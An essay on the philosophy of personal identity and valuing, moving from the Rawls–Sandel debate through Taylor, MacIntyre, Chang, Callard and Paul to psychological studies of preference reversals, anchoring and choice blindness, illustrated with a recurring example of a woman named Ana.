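Rawls (1985), in *Justice as Fairness*, answered Sandel by name. He called the original position a *device of representation*, a way of showing which reasons should count when citizens choose principles of justice. For example, we don't think being rich is a good reason to support principles that favour the rich, so the people in the original position do not know whether they are rich. Anyone can adopt their position by reasoning under the same restrictions. Doing so no more commits us to a theory of the self than playing Monopoly commits us to thinking we are landlords in a desperate rivalry.

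This is a good defence of the original position, whose inhabitants Rawls described elsewhere as artificial agents. But the sentence on page 560 is about moral persons in general, not those agents, and it helps to explain why the original position suits people like us. Sandel pressed this point in 1994, arguing that the device carries weight only if its design reflects something about the people who will live under the principles. In a footnote, Rawls doubted that any passage in his book required Sandel's reading, but said the essential question was whether the theory could be understood without it.

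The political theorist Amy Gutmann argued in a 1985 article that Rawls's theory doesn't need a self that comes before its ends. It relies instead on facts that might have been otherwise. People share an interest in things like income and self-respect, they disagree about religion and family life, and they value being free to choose how to live. Gutmann concedes that Rawls must also deny that a community can form people so completely that they are unable to appreciate justice. That is still a claim about what people are like, but it is far weaker than the claim that no end is ever part of anyone.

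Other communitarians complained that liberals imagine people who exist, or could flourish, apart from any society. Daniel Bell, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that this does not fit Rawls. Part III of Rawls's book, which Bell says few readers reached, closely examines the psychological and social conditions under which people come to care about justice. Children first come to love and trust the parents who love them, then learn the standards that go with being a pupil, a friend or a team-mate, and only later care about principles of justice for their own sake. Rawls also thought that nobody can develop all their abilities alone, and that people share, through their communities, in the abilities others have developed.

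Bell is right about Rawls, but his reply doesn't answer Sandel's argument. How Ana came to be the person she is doesn't settle whether any of her ends are now part of her. Her parents could have raised her to be able to stand back from every attachment she has, including her attachment to them.

### The tyranny of dualism

Gutmann's main complaint is that Sandel's argument gives readers only two options. Either people's identities are independent of their ends, so they are entirely free to choose a life, or their community constitutes their identities, so they are bound by ends that society has given them. She calls this "the tyranny of dualism" and thinks common sense rightly rejects both options.

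Gutmann's example is Geraldine Ferraro, the Democratic candidate for vice-president in 1984, who came from a working-class Italian Catholic family. Gutmann says Ferraro would have found "Who am I?" no easier to answer than "What ends should I choose?" Being a woman, a Catholic or an American does not come with a single idea of what is good. Some roles do, such as nursing, which comes with the aim of caring for the sick, but many people become nurses because they already think that aim is worthwhile.

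This is a problem for anyone who thinks people can learn their ends simply by looking at their social roles. It is less of a problem for Sandel, who says that attachments "partly define" a person and that the distance she can take from her history is "always precarious and provisional". Because he allows some distance, Gutmann's picture of the fully bound self is to that extent unfair to him.

The charge is fairer as a criticism of how Sandel treats Rawls. A person could have a definite character and survive losing it, which is a middle position between a self with no character and a self defined by its attachments. Ana might be stubborn, devoted to her father and bad at being idle, and still be Ana if all of that changed. She could learn a great deal by reflecting on these traits, just as a man can discover that he has an accent even though it isn't essential to who he is. So Ana could still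 have things to discover about herself even if none of her ends is essential to her. Rawls never needed to accept Sandel's further claim that everything within the bounds of the prior self is "transparent".

Sandel could reply that this kind of discovery gives a person no reason to keep what they discover. The man with the accent may keep it or lose it. Likewise, if Ana discovers only that she has been devoted to her father for thirty years, she still has to decide whether to continue. A constitutive end is supposed to give her a reason to continue, because giving it up would mean giving up part of herself. The disagreement therefore depends on whether an end's being part of someone's identity is a reason to keep it.

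The same question applies to Sandel's claim that Rawls's person does not really choose. If matching options to given desires is not choosing, it is hard to see why matching options to a given identity would be. Sandel admits there may be "a certain ultimate contingency" in a person's having become who she is. He can answer that Ana helps shape her identity when she interprets it, but only finds and counts her desires. But Rawls's person also thinks about which desires to cultivate, so the contrast is less sharp than Sandel makes it.

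### Questioning one end at a time

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka stated the liberal view in a way that doesn't require a bare self. Liberals need only hold that "no end or goal is exempt from possible re-examination", as he put it in a 1989 book quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this view, a person could question any one of her ends at some time, even if she could never question all of them at once.

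When Ana questions her career, she can rely on her love for her father, her sense of fairness and her need for money. Next year she may question how much she owes her father, and rely on what she has learned about her work. Each time she compares one life full of attachments with another. She can therefore ask who she is, and change her mind about the answer, without imagining herself with no ends. Sandel also allows people to revise their identities from inside their own history. He and Kymlicka therefore disagree mainly about whether the ends a person is questioning are part of her while she questions them, and much less about how reflection works.

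Liberals care about re-examining ends largely because some ends are bad for the people who have them. Bell's example is an oppressed woman who needs to be able to question traditional ideas of a good wife and mother. Suppose Rosa grew up believing that a good wife leaves money and decisions to her husband. The role organises her days, her friends share it, and she can hardly imagine herself without it. It seems to fit Sandel's description of a constitutive end. If Rosa asks who she is, she may correctly conclude that she is an obedient wife, but she also needs to ask whether that is a good thing to be.

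Sandel could reply that Rosa's identity has other parts too. She may be a mother who wants her daughter to have a say in her own life, or a Christian who believes that men and women are equal before God, and either could give her a reason to reject obedience. People often do leave oppressive roles in this way. But Rosa then has to judge which part of her identity deserves more loyalty, and she cannot judge whether an attachment is worth having just by discovering that it is part of who she is.

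Saying that Rosa simply chose new ends would also be misleading, because if she leaves, she will probably say that she came to see the arrangement as unfair. She may be wrong about that, but she is not saying that her desire for independence outgrew her desire to obey. Her desire for independence may even have been weaker than her desire to obey on the day she left.

### Attachments that a person cannot set aside

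Sandel's supporters can answer Kymlicka by pointing to attachments that people cannot give up. In Bell's examples, a psychoanalyst might say that a person cannot choose to stop being attached to her mother, and that trying could have perverse effects. An anthropologist might say that an Inuit person cannot suddenly decide to stop being Inuit. A gay rights activist might say that gay people neither can nor should repress their sexual identity. Bell notes that one such attachment would refute the claim that people can revise and reject any of their ends.

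However, being Inuit or gay is not itself an end, since it is not something a person pursues. Giving up an attachment is also different from re-examining it. Rosa may be unable to stop loving her mother and still conclude that her mother taught her something false about marriage. She might then see her mother less often, argue with her, or raise her own daughter differently. Most of these examples show that a person can examine an attachment and still have it afterwards. Liberals who describe people as free to revise their ends tend to understate this limit on choice, but it doesn't exempt any end from re-examination.

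Bell also imagines an attachment so deep that a person cannot really bring it to conscious awareness, and so important that losing it would leave her seriously disturbed. This would be an exception to Kymlicka's claim, but it would not help Sandel much, because she could not discover the attachment by reflecting on who she is. Someone else might infer it from her behaviour, as a psychoanalyst would, but cognitive agency was supposed to explain a different kind of discovery.

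### Rawls retreats to politics

In his 1985 article, Rawls said that his theory needed only a *political* conception of the person, which describes how citizens regard one another when they discuss justice. He did not defend the prior self as an account of people in general. A citizen who changes her religion still owns the same property and has the same basic rights, so her *public identity* is unchanged, even though her *nonpublic identity*, which includes her deepest convictions and attachments, may be completely different. Rawls's example is Saul of Tarsus, who became Paul the Apostle on the road to Damascus.

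Rawls now said much the same about private life as Sandel had. He wrote that people may find it "simply unthinkable" to view themselves apart from certain convictions and loyalties. If they suddenly lost these, they might be disoriented and see no point in carrying on. But Rawls did not want principles of justice to depend on this or any other theory of the self. He argued that people in free societies have disagreed deeply about religion and philosophy since the Reformation, and that only the oppressive use of state power could make them agree. He proposed to extend religious toleration to philosophical disputes, including the one about what a person is.

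Rawls had drawn a similar line between public and private in lectures in 1980, and Sandel had already objected to it in his book. Sandel argued that if the bounds of the self are not fixed in private life, public loyalties, such as those to a city or a cause, could also become part of it. Mansfield compared the new public self to the traditional dress code in tennis, which lets players wear any colour as long as it is white. He doubted that this self was neutral between different ideas of the person.

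In his 1994 review, Sandel asked why people should set aside their moral and religious convictions when they act as citizens. Under Rawls's political conception, a claim has weight because a citizen makes it, whatever her reasons. Sandel objected that this treats duties of conscience as "just things people want". He thought moral and religious claims sometimes matter too much to set aside for the sake of agreement. In 1858 Stephen Douglas wanted to leave slavery to the people of each territory because Americans disagreed about it. Abraham Lincoln replied that nobody who thought slavery was wrong could consistently say he did not care how they voted. Sandel also argued that people disagree about justice as well as the good life, so disagreement alone can't explain why the state should be neutral only about the good life.

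These are objections to a theory of politics, and they could succeed even if Rawls had been right about the self. Bell concludes that the debate over the self was "somewhat misconceived", because liberal politics never depended on its outcome. But Rawls's retreat left open how people find out what they value. Philosophers still argue about the original charge. Barman and Panda (2025) defend Rawls against Sandel's claim that his theory presupposes an "ontologically empty" self, an abstract self with no content of its own.

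### Reflection is more than weighing wants

Sandel's argument makes Rawls's self emptier than it has to be, and his own alternative gives Rosa too little help. But these replies don't refute his premise that reflecting on ends involves more than measuring how strongly one wants things. Kymlicka and Gutmann can accept it as easily as Sandel can, and Rosa relies on it when she concludes that the arrangement she grew up with is unfair.

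Suppose Ana's desire to move to Lisbon has a strength of 7 and her desire to stay has a strength of 6. If all she could do was weigh them, she would go. But when she thinks about why she wants to go, she realises she mostly wants to impress a colleague who once beat her to a promotion. She decides that this is a poor reason to move abroad, and she stays.

A defender of preferences could say that her desire for Lisbon fell to 3 after reflection. This may be true, and 3 and 6 would then predict her choice correctly. But the new numbers give only the result of her thinking. They would be the same if she had simply become bored with the idea of Lisbon.

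The defender could also say that Ana had a further desire all along, such as a desire not to act out of rivalry. Lewis's account of valuing as desiring to desire suggests this kind of answer. But if Ana acts on the further desire only because it is strong, an equally strong wish to be more competitive would have been just as good a basis for deciding. If she acts on it because she thinks rivalry is a bad reason for moving abroad, she has judged one of her desires and not merely compared its strength with another's.

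Followers of Hume will say that this judgement expresses one more desire. They may be right, but they can still accept that it plays a different role from her desire for Lisbon, because it affects how much that desire should count. Sandel's premise requires only this difference, so it is compatible with several views about what Ana is doing when she judges her desires. She might be recognising something that was true of her before the offer, seeing that some reasons are better than others, or deciding what kind of person to be.

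## Can a value be partly found and partly made?

When Ana decides that rivalry is a poor reason to move to Lisbon, she judges one of her desires to be unworthy, however strong it is. Charles Taylor called this *strong evaluation*, an idea he introduced in *Responsibility for Self* (1976), which he later revised and republished as "What Is Human Agency?". He argued that people do not choose what they find worthwhile, but help to shape it when they try to say what it is. Several later philosophers have also held that a value can be partly found and partly made, though they disagree about which part is found and which is made.

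### Weighing desires and judging them

Taylor's *simple weigher* compares options only by how much they attract him. Suppose he is hungry but puts off lunch because waiting lets him both swim and eat. He works out consequences and resists an impulse, but he counts something as good simply because he wants it, and he gives up one desire only when circumstances stop him from satisfying both. If he could swim straight after eating, he would have no reason to wait.

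A *strong evaluator* also asks what kind of life a desire belongs to. Taylor gives the example of a man who wants to run from danger but stays because running would be cowardly. No change in circumstances would let him both run and be brave, because resisting that impulse is part of being brave. Words like "brave" and "cowardly" express what philosophers call *thick concepts*, which both describe and evaluate. People also understand these concepts by contrast, so nobody knows what courage is without some idea of cowardice. Someone who has never swum, however, can still understand the pleasure of lunch.

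People can see the same struggle either way. Taylor imagines a man who eats too much cake. The man may find this degrading and want to be someone whose higher aims govern his appetites. Or a friend may persuade him that the only real issues are his cholesterol and his trouble with stairs, and that his shame is left over from a childhood fear of punishment. Taylor does not try to prove the friend wrong, but he finds it implausible that people only ever judge their desires the way the friend does.

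One worry is that this makes ordinary people sound like philosophers. Ana's father has never explained why he cooks for her every Friday, and if anyone asked, he would probably say that it's what you do. Taylor says that a strong evaluator can articulate why one option is better, which seems to leave the father out. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) discusses a related doubt raised by the American philosopher Owen Flanagan. Flanagan pointed out that people scratch where it itches, and that even highly moral people plan their holidays much as a weigher would. He added that if any ranking of desires as better or worse is enough to make someone a strong evaluator, then a person convinced that her clothes are superior is one too.

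Meijer replies that Taylor never thought every choice involved a judgement of worth, and that he deliberately included standards outside morality, such as aesthetic ones, so the snob counts as a strong evaluator. The simple weigher is an imaginary figure, meant to show what a person would be like without any such standards. This answers Flanagan's point about holidays but not the worry about Ana's father. In the father's case, a better reply is Taylor's remark that people's deepest evaluations are the hardest to put into words. If the father forgot to lay Ana's place, he would be ashamed, and not just sorry to have missed her. If shame of this kind is enough, strong evaluation is common and needs little vocabulary. But then Taylor has to drop the suggestion that being articulate separates the strong evaluator from the simple weigher.

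Another critic, Paul Johnston, objected that a person could regard all her commitments as dispositions she happened to acquire. Taylor answered, in an interview that Meijer quotes, that you may not care about losing your taste for ice cream, but you would care about losing your concern for people being tortured. Most people would agree, which is good evidence about how people regard some of their values. But a follower of Hume could still count their concern about torture as one more preference. Taylor later argued that making a strong evaluation by its nature involves claiming that it is true, but people can be wrong when they make such claims.

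### Sartre's student

Taylor argued that people do not choose their strong evaluations, using an example that Jean-Paul Sartre had used to support the opposite view. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre describes a student who came to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student's brother had died in the offensive of 1940, his father was inclined to collaborate, and his mother lived only for him. He could stay with her or try to reach England and join the Free French. He would certainly help his mother by staying. Leaving might let him help a whole nation, but he might also end up in an office filling in forms.

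Sartre thought that neither Christian teaching nor Kant's ethics could settle whether the student should stay with his mother. The student proposed to follow his stronger feeling. Sartre objected that the student could find out how much he loved his mother only by staying with her, so he could not use the strength of his love to decide. He told the student, "You are free, therefore choose — that is to say, invent."

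Taylor calls a choice that rests on no reasons a *radical choice*. He agrees that the student may have to make one between his mother and the Resistance. But the student has a dilemma only because both already have a claim on him. If he had created the claims by choosing them, he could end his misery by declaring one of them void. He could also give himself an equally painful dilemma about whether to get an ice cream.

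Taylor then replaces the Resistance with a holiday on the Riviera, which the man could take instead of staying with his ill mother. He ought to stay, although he might not. Could he have created that obligation by choosing it? If so, neither option is dutiful or selfish before he chooses, and he has only their attractions to go on. If he consults those, he is a simple weigher who will afterwards call his preference a duty. If he ignores them too, it is hard to see how he is choosing at all. And if he gradually realises that he owes it to her to stay, he has recognised an obligation rather than created one.

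Cohen (2008), in *Existentialist Voluntarism as a Source of Normativity*, defends radical choice against this argument. He says Taylor assumes that the self has a settled character before it chooses, which Sartre denied. Cohen's own view is more modest. People spend most of their lives with ends they did not choose, and their dilemmas arise from these ends. But when the reasons on each side are equally compelling, a person can settle the dilemma with a choice based on nothing. Cohen thinks the choice still belongs to the person, because it came from his will and nothing outside him caused it.

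Anyone who holds the modest view accepts Taylor's main point, that the claims come first. Cohen and Taylor still disagree about how far a person can step back. Cohen thinks people can occasionally detach themselves from all their ends at once, whereas Taylor thinks someone without their deepest evaluations would break down as a person. Both would say that Ana cannot cancel her father's claim on her just by deciding that he has none. She may still go to Lisbon, but she would be leaving someone who needed her.

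### Putting a value into words

Taylor describes strong evaluations as *articulations*, attempts to put into words an initially confused or half-formed sense of what matters. Describing a desire differently can change it, whereas calling a table brown leaves the table as it was. When the man who eats too much cake accepts that his problem is cholesterol, he still wants to give up cake, but no longer for the sake of his self-respect, and his struggle feels different.

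Before Ana told her friend that she had found out what mattered to her, she felt a mixture of worry, fondness and guilt about the forty Fridays. Saying it turned this mixture into something she could act on. She had been going because she was worried about the stairs, but the next week she went because the dinners mattered to her. On Sandel's account of cognitive agency, she discovered an end by reflecting on who she was. Taylor adds that she also changed the end by describing it, and some methods of asking people about their values now use this idea.

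Ana's words can be wrong even though they change what they describe, because, Taylor argues, an articulation has to be faithful to "a largely inarticulated sense of what is of decisive importance". Ana had that sense before she found any words for it, and some words do not fit it. If she says she goes for the cooking, that does not explain why she still goes when her father orders pizza, or why she lay awake after his fall. She should also be suspicious of a description that flatters her or that she has picked up from the people around her. Taylor thinks picking one up from others is by far the easiest way to get a description.

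Ana has no neutral language in which to compare two descriptions of herself. Taylor says that when she questions her most basic terms, she can only return to the half-formed sense they were meant to express and be ready to see it differently. He later suggested that people could assess the change from one view to another even if they had no independent measure of either. If Ana gives up the cooking story because she sees that it left out her fear of losing her father, she has corrected a mistake, but she could not describe the reverse change as a correction.

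This rules out some descriptions but may leave more than one. Ana could say that she owes her father these evenings, or that she loves his company, and both may fit what she felt in December. If she decides that she owes him the evenings, the dinners may become a duty she is relieved to finish. If she decides that she loves his company, she may come to miss him on the other six days. Neither description was false at the start, but after a year the one she chose will be truer than it was, and to that extent she will have made the value herself.

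A more serious difficulty is that a bad articulation can destroy the evidence against it. Taylor says that the man's shame may disappear once he thinks of cake as a health problem. If the shame was only a childhood fear, losing it is a relief. But if he was right to feel that he was wasting his life, he has lost the feeling that was evidence of it, though an old friend might remember it better than he does.

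### Learning a value from the inside

Alasdair MacIntyre thought people learn much of what is worth caring about by doing things with others. In *After Virtue* (1981) he imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no particular wish to play, giving the child candy for playing and more for winning. As long as the child plays only for candy, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. But in time he may come to care about the skill, imagination and competitive intensity that good chess requires. Cheating would then deprive him of what he is playing for.

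MacIntyre calls candy an *external good* of chess, because people can get it in other ways. A well-played attack is an *internal good*. Nobody can describe what is good about it without talking about chess or a game like it, and people learn to recognise it by playing. For MacIntyre, a *practice* is a complex cooperative activity with internal goods and standards of excellence. Farming is a practice, but planting turnips is not. He counts making and sustaining a family as a practice, so Ana may have learned things at her father's table that she could not have learned by thinking about him at work. She found goods there that other people had made, and she and her father may add to them.

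A beginner has to accept that more experienced people can judge a practice better than she can. This is sensible in chess, but Rosa's mother could have used the same reasoning to tell her that only an obedient wife can see what is good about obedience. MacIntyre admitted that some practices might be evil, so he thought people also had to ask how a practice fits into a whole life. He compared a life to a medieval quest. Unlike a miner, who knows what gold is before he starts digging, someone on a quest begins with a rough idea of what she is looking for and comes to understand it properly only by dealing with the dangers and distractions she meets. At twenty, Ana thought that a good life meant a successful career, and after the winter of her father's fall she can say what that idea left out.

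MacIntyre provisionally concluded that the good life is one spent seeking the good life. This implies that a person who has stopped asking what the good life is has gone wrong, so the conclusion is less empty than it sounds. But someone could also spend decades seeking in the wrong direction. To tell progress from drift, MacIntyre relied on the virtues and on the traditions in which people grow up, and Rosa would get very different advice from different traditions.

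### When reasons run out

For Taylor and MacIntyre, people shape values mainly while trying to understand them. Ruth Chang thinks people can also create reasons by an act of will. *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (Chang 2013) examines what changes when you commit to someone. Suppose you are seeing a man called Harry, who is in hospital. Before you commit to him, his full bedpan looks like the nurses' job. Afterwards, it may strike you as a reason to empty it yourself. Chang argues that no belief, desire or intention explains this change. In her view, committing to Harry means *willing* his needs to be reasons for you, much as someone can give a new word a meaning by deciding what it will mean.

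Chang calls reasons of this kind *voluntarist* and all others *given*. The reason not to cause pointless suffering is given, because nobody has to will it. A person can create a voluntarist reason only when her given reasons don't settle what to do. This happens especially when two options are *on a par*, meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

Suppose Ana has thought carefully about Lisbon and cannot say that going would be better or worse than staying. If the two were exactly equal, another 500 euros a year in Lisbon ought to decide the matter, so if the money makes no difference to her, they were not equal. Some philosophers say that one option is better and she doesn't know it, or that the word "better" is too vague to give an answer. But if Chang is right and the options are on a par, Ana can commit herself to her father, and his loneliness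 then gives her a further reason to stay. Her commitment doesn't give her brother that reason. Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, uses the same idea to explain why one rational person may have most reason to work on Wall Street and another to teach.

Chang's account may fit the Friday dinners less well, because once her father had fallen, Ana's given reasons may simply have favoured dinner. But Chang allows that people can commit themselves without deciding to and notice it only later, just as they can discover that they have been angry with a friend. Ana could therefore be right to say that she "found out" what mattered to her, even if what she found was a commitment she had willed weeks before.

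There are two reasons to think this is more than just choosing. First, Chang says that given reasons limit what a person can achieve by willing. A gangster can will the pleasure of revenge to be a reason for shooting his rival in the kneecaps, but he cannot make it true that he ought to do it, because a voluntarist reason never changes what someone ought to do when the given reasons already settle it. Second, a commitment affects later decisions in a way that a coin toss does not. If Ana stays because the coin came down heads, her father's loneliness counts for no more next year than it did before.

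Chang accepts, though, that within those limits Ana has no reason to will one thing rather than another. She might have good reasons to make some commitment but none to make this particular one. This is close to Cohen's radical choice. Chang adds that the choice then gives Ana a real reason. Anyone who doubts that will think Ana simply chose to stay and then became more attached to her choice.

Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, raises a different objection. If Ana creates a reason by willing it, she can apparently get rid of it by ceasing to will it. Suppose she skips dinner to go to a party. It is unclear whether she has broken her commitment or just ended it, and a commitment she cannot break does not bind her. Chang points out that her father will have come to rely on her. Schaab replies that this shows how she can fail her father, but not how she can break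 the commitment itself. He proposes that committing means holding oneself accountable, as in a promise to oneself, so that being released from a commitment differs from not turning up.

Chang replies that a commitment lasts as long as the other person's needs still strike you as reasons. If Ana stands at the party thinking about the empty place at her father's table, she is still committed and is acting against her commitment. This account allows for failure, but it doesn't explain why Ana would be at fault if she deliberately stopped caring. Schaab's proposal does explain this, but it also implies that a man who loses interest in the piano without releasing himself from his commitment has failed in an obligation to himself, which seems harsh.

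### Acting on a value before one understands it

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who try to acquire a value they cannot yet fully appreciate. One example is a student who takes a class in classical music to learn to love it. For now she finds symphonies long, so she promises herself chocolate if she listens to the end. She wants more than the chocolate, which she could eat without listening, but she does not yet love the music enough to listen without a reward. Callard says the student acts on a *proleptic reason*, which the student treats as a temporary substitute for a better reason she expects to grasp later.

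This is meant to solve a puzzle about how people could give themselves new values. If a new value follows from those a person already has, it isn't really new. If it doesn't, she seems to have no reason to acquire it, and it looks like something that merely happens to her. Callard answers that the student is trying to live up to a standard that her present values do not set. She will understand that standard only when she has become a better listener, but she already knows that her present understanding is poor.

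Suppose the first dinners after the fall bore Ana. Her father talks about football, she looks at her phone, and she goes mainly because her brother would complain if she didn't. But she suspects that looking after a parent is good in some way she is too impatient to see. By spring she notices when he is hiding pain, and she would not want anyone else to sit with him. On Callard's account, Ana worked to acquire this value, so she deserves some credit for it, but she did not decide what was good about looking after him.

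Callard describes this as learning, which assumes there is something to learn. A recruit to a strict sect may also act on reasons he expects to understand later, and after a few years he may be sure he does. Both he and Ana will say they used to be blind to what they now value. A defender of Callard can reply that Ana should be able to explain what she used to miss in terms her brother can check. This test is useful, but a well-spoken recruit might also pass it. People need some other reason to think that caring for a parent is worthwhile and obeying the sect is not.

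### Experiences that change the judge

L. A. Paul is less confident that people can plan such changes rationally. Her *Transformative Experience* (2014) begins with an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they tell you it is wonderful but no human could understand why. An experience can teach a person something she could not have learned in any other way, as a first taste of durian does. It can also change what she cares about. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it does both, and thinks having a child often is.

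Calculating an expected utility requires a value for each outcome, but Paul objects that someone who has never had a child cannot work out the value of being a parent by imagining it. Even if she could, she would have to decide whether to judge by her current preferences or the ones she would have afterwards. In the economist's version of Ana's story, only her estimate of how long her father had left changed. On Paul's view, a winter of looking after him could also have changed how much she valued dinner and overtime.

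Knowing this in advance would not have told Ana what to do. If she had kept working, she might have become even more attached to her job. She might have been glad afterwards whichever she chose, so her being glad is weak evidence that she chose well. Paul suggests that people in this position can instead ask whether they want to find out what the new life is like and who they would become, but does not claim that the later preferences are the true ones.

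Ana could ask people who have cared for their parents, or look at surveys of them. Paul thinks that if she relied on these alone, she would be giving up her own point of view on how she wants to live. This seems too strict, since people sensibly rely on others' experience when they lack their own. Many of Ana's reasons also have nothing to do with what the dinners will be like for her. For example, she can know that her father can't manage the stairs without imagining the experience.

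Callard objects that people rarely change through a single decision. A couple who want a child may spend years watching their friends' children and talking about names, and by the time they decide, they already understand a little of what they are choosing. Callard's account fits how Ana responded to her father's fall, since she made many small decisions over the winter. Paul's account fits the fall itself better, because it was sudden and not something Ana aspired to.

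### What each position counts as a mistake

All these philosophers think a person can be wrong about something when she comes to value the dinners, but they disagree about what.

| Position | What Ana could get wrong | Where she could make no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Sartre, on radical choice | Thinking that a rule or a feeling has already decided for her | Which value to invent, since no value settles the matter before she chooses |
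| Taylor, on articulation | Describing what matters to her in words that distort it | Choosing between two descriptions that fit equally well |
| MacIntyre, on practices and the quest | Judging family life before she has learned its goods, or thinking a career was all she was looking for | Starting with only a rough idea of a good life |
| Chang, on commitment | Misjudging her given reasons, or failing to notice that she has already committed herself | Committing to either of two options that are on a par |
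| Callard, on aspiration | Taking her early, partial grasp of the value for the whole of it, or aspiring to something worthless | Acting on a reason that she knows to be incomplete |
| Paul, on transformative experience | Predicting what caring for her father will be like, or what she will prefer afterwards | Having different preferences afterwards, which need not correct the earlier ones |

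## Do people have settled preferences for their choices to reveal?

Ana can only notice that she prefers the Friday dinners if she already prefers them. Economists who infer preferences from choices usually assume that people already have preferences, and that asking in a different way would get the same answer. Psychologists began testing this assumption around 1970, first with gambles and later with wine, unpleasant noises, photographs of strangers and political opinions. People's answers often depended on how the question was asked.

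### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 male undergraduates pairs of bets with about the same expected value. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The students first chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and stated the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

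A student who prefers the safe bet should ask a higher price for it than for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 students (73 percent) asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. They had rated these preferences just as strong as their others, so they were probably not indifferent between the bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough, whereas people choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

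These students were only imagining the bets. For *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), Lichtenstein and Slovic took the experiment to a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people played with their own money. When players had chosen the safe bet from a favourable pair, they priced the long shot higher 81 percent of the time. When they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher 10 percent of the time. Players also chose between bets they could expect to lose, and when they had chosen the long shot, they put a worse price on it than on the safer bet 76 percent of the time. A habit of asking high prices cannot explain this, because with bad bets it would have worked against the reversal.

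The effect is still large. Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel's *Attention and salience in preference reversals* reports two preregistered experiments, one online with 256 people and one in a Zurich laboratory with 64. Among people who chose safe bets, average reversal rates were between 60 and 70 percent, whether or not a second bet was on screen during pricing.

But reversals nearly disappear when people don't have to name a price. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, had 184 people choose eight times between an 80 percent chance of £12 and a 25 percent chance of £50. They also chose repeatedly between each bet and various certain sums, which let the researchers estimate what each bet was worth to them. By this measure only 13 people reversed, compared with 118 when they stated values directly. Of those 118, 85 chose the £12 bet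 all eight times but typically valued the £50 bet at more than £12, the most the bet they chose could pay.

People's answers were consistent within each task. Those who stated a high value for one long shot nearly always stated a high value for another (a rank correlation of 0.92). But the values they stated for a long shot correlated only weakly with the values their choices implied (0.17). Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which task measures people's true preferences. Their results are compatible with people having fairly steady, somewhat noisy preferences when choosing, and doing something quite different when asked for a number.

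Suppose Ana's assistant asks whether she would rather go to dinner or work late, and she chooses dinner. If it asks how much her employer would have to pay her to miss dinner, she may start from her overtime rate and name a sum low enough to suggest that she doesn't value dinner much. An assistant that asked only one of these questions would not find out that the answers conflict.

### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

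In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students wrote down whether they would buy each one for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent of the class valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better of two wines above the other.

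The researchers suggest that a buyer starts with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose she would pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine, and she says yes when asked whether she would pay $25. That answer sets a precedent, and she will be willing to pay more than $25 for a better wine. Her later answers are consistent with one another because she remembers the first one.

This is a problem for revealed-preference theorists, who treat consistent choices as a sign of an underlying preference. Someone who remembers her past choices and dislikes contradicting herself can satisfy the axioms even if her first choice was an accident. Ana may have taken her first Friday shift because a colleague was ill, and taken the next thirty-nine because she had come to see herself as someone who works on Fridays.

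The students may not have known what owning a keyboard would be like, so in a second experiment Ariely and colleagues played 132 people a 30-second high-pitched scream over headphones. They then asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Although everyone had just heard the noise, the 10-cent group went on to ask for about 40 cents on average to hear more of it, and the 50-cent group asked for about 60. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec later found that people sometimes cannot tell whether an experience is good or bad even after they have sampled it.

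Later studies have mostly found smaller effects. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of prices and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the suggested number, or *anchor*, and the price people stated. When the anchor was openly random, the correlation was 0.21, so the anchor accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in prices. In the original experiment with the business students, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. Anchors with some relevance to the product had a larger effect (0.42), but a sensible buyer may treat a relevant number as information. Even the 50 cents in the noise experiment may have struck people as a hint about the going rate.

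*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) also describes the results for preferences as inconsistent, unlike the robust effects in classic anchoring tasks. A much larger meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effects on judgements of all kinds. People's answers after high and low anchors differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, but the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was random or when people had incentives. Li and colleagues, however, found no clear effect of incentives. An arbitrary number probably does change how much people say they will pay, but the threefold differences reported in 2003 are not typical.

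### Defending a choice one did not make

*Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) discusses how arbitrary influences like these can persist through a long series of decisions. Johansson and Hall are best known for experiments on *choice blindness*, in which people don't notice that they were given something other than what they chose. In 2005 they and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had picked it.

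Participants noticed the switch at the time on about 13 percent of those trials. Including those who later said they had suspected something raises the figure to only about a quarter. Many of the others readily explained the choice, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photo they were holding. When the group switched jams and teas on 180 supermarket shoppers, the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches.

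Faces and jam matter little to most people, so the group turned to morality and politics. In 2012 they gave 160 people a survey that secretly reversed the meaning of two moral statements after they had been rated. When asked to explain their ratings, 69 percent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers on political issues in two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants. In the first, participants corrected only half of the alterations. A week later their attitudes were still shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger if they had argued for them.

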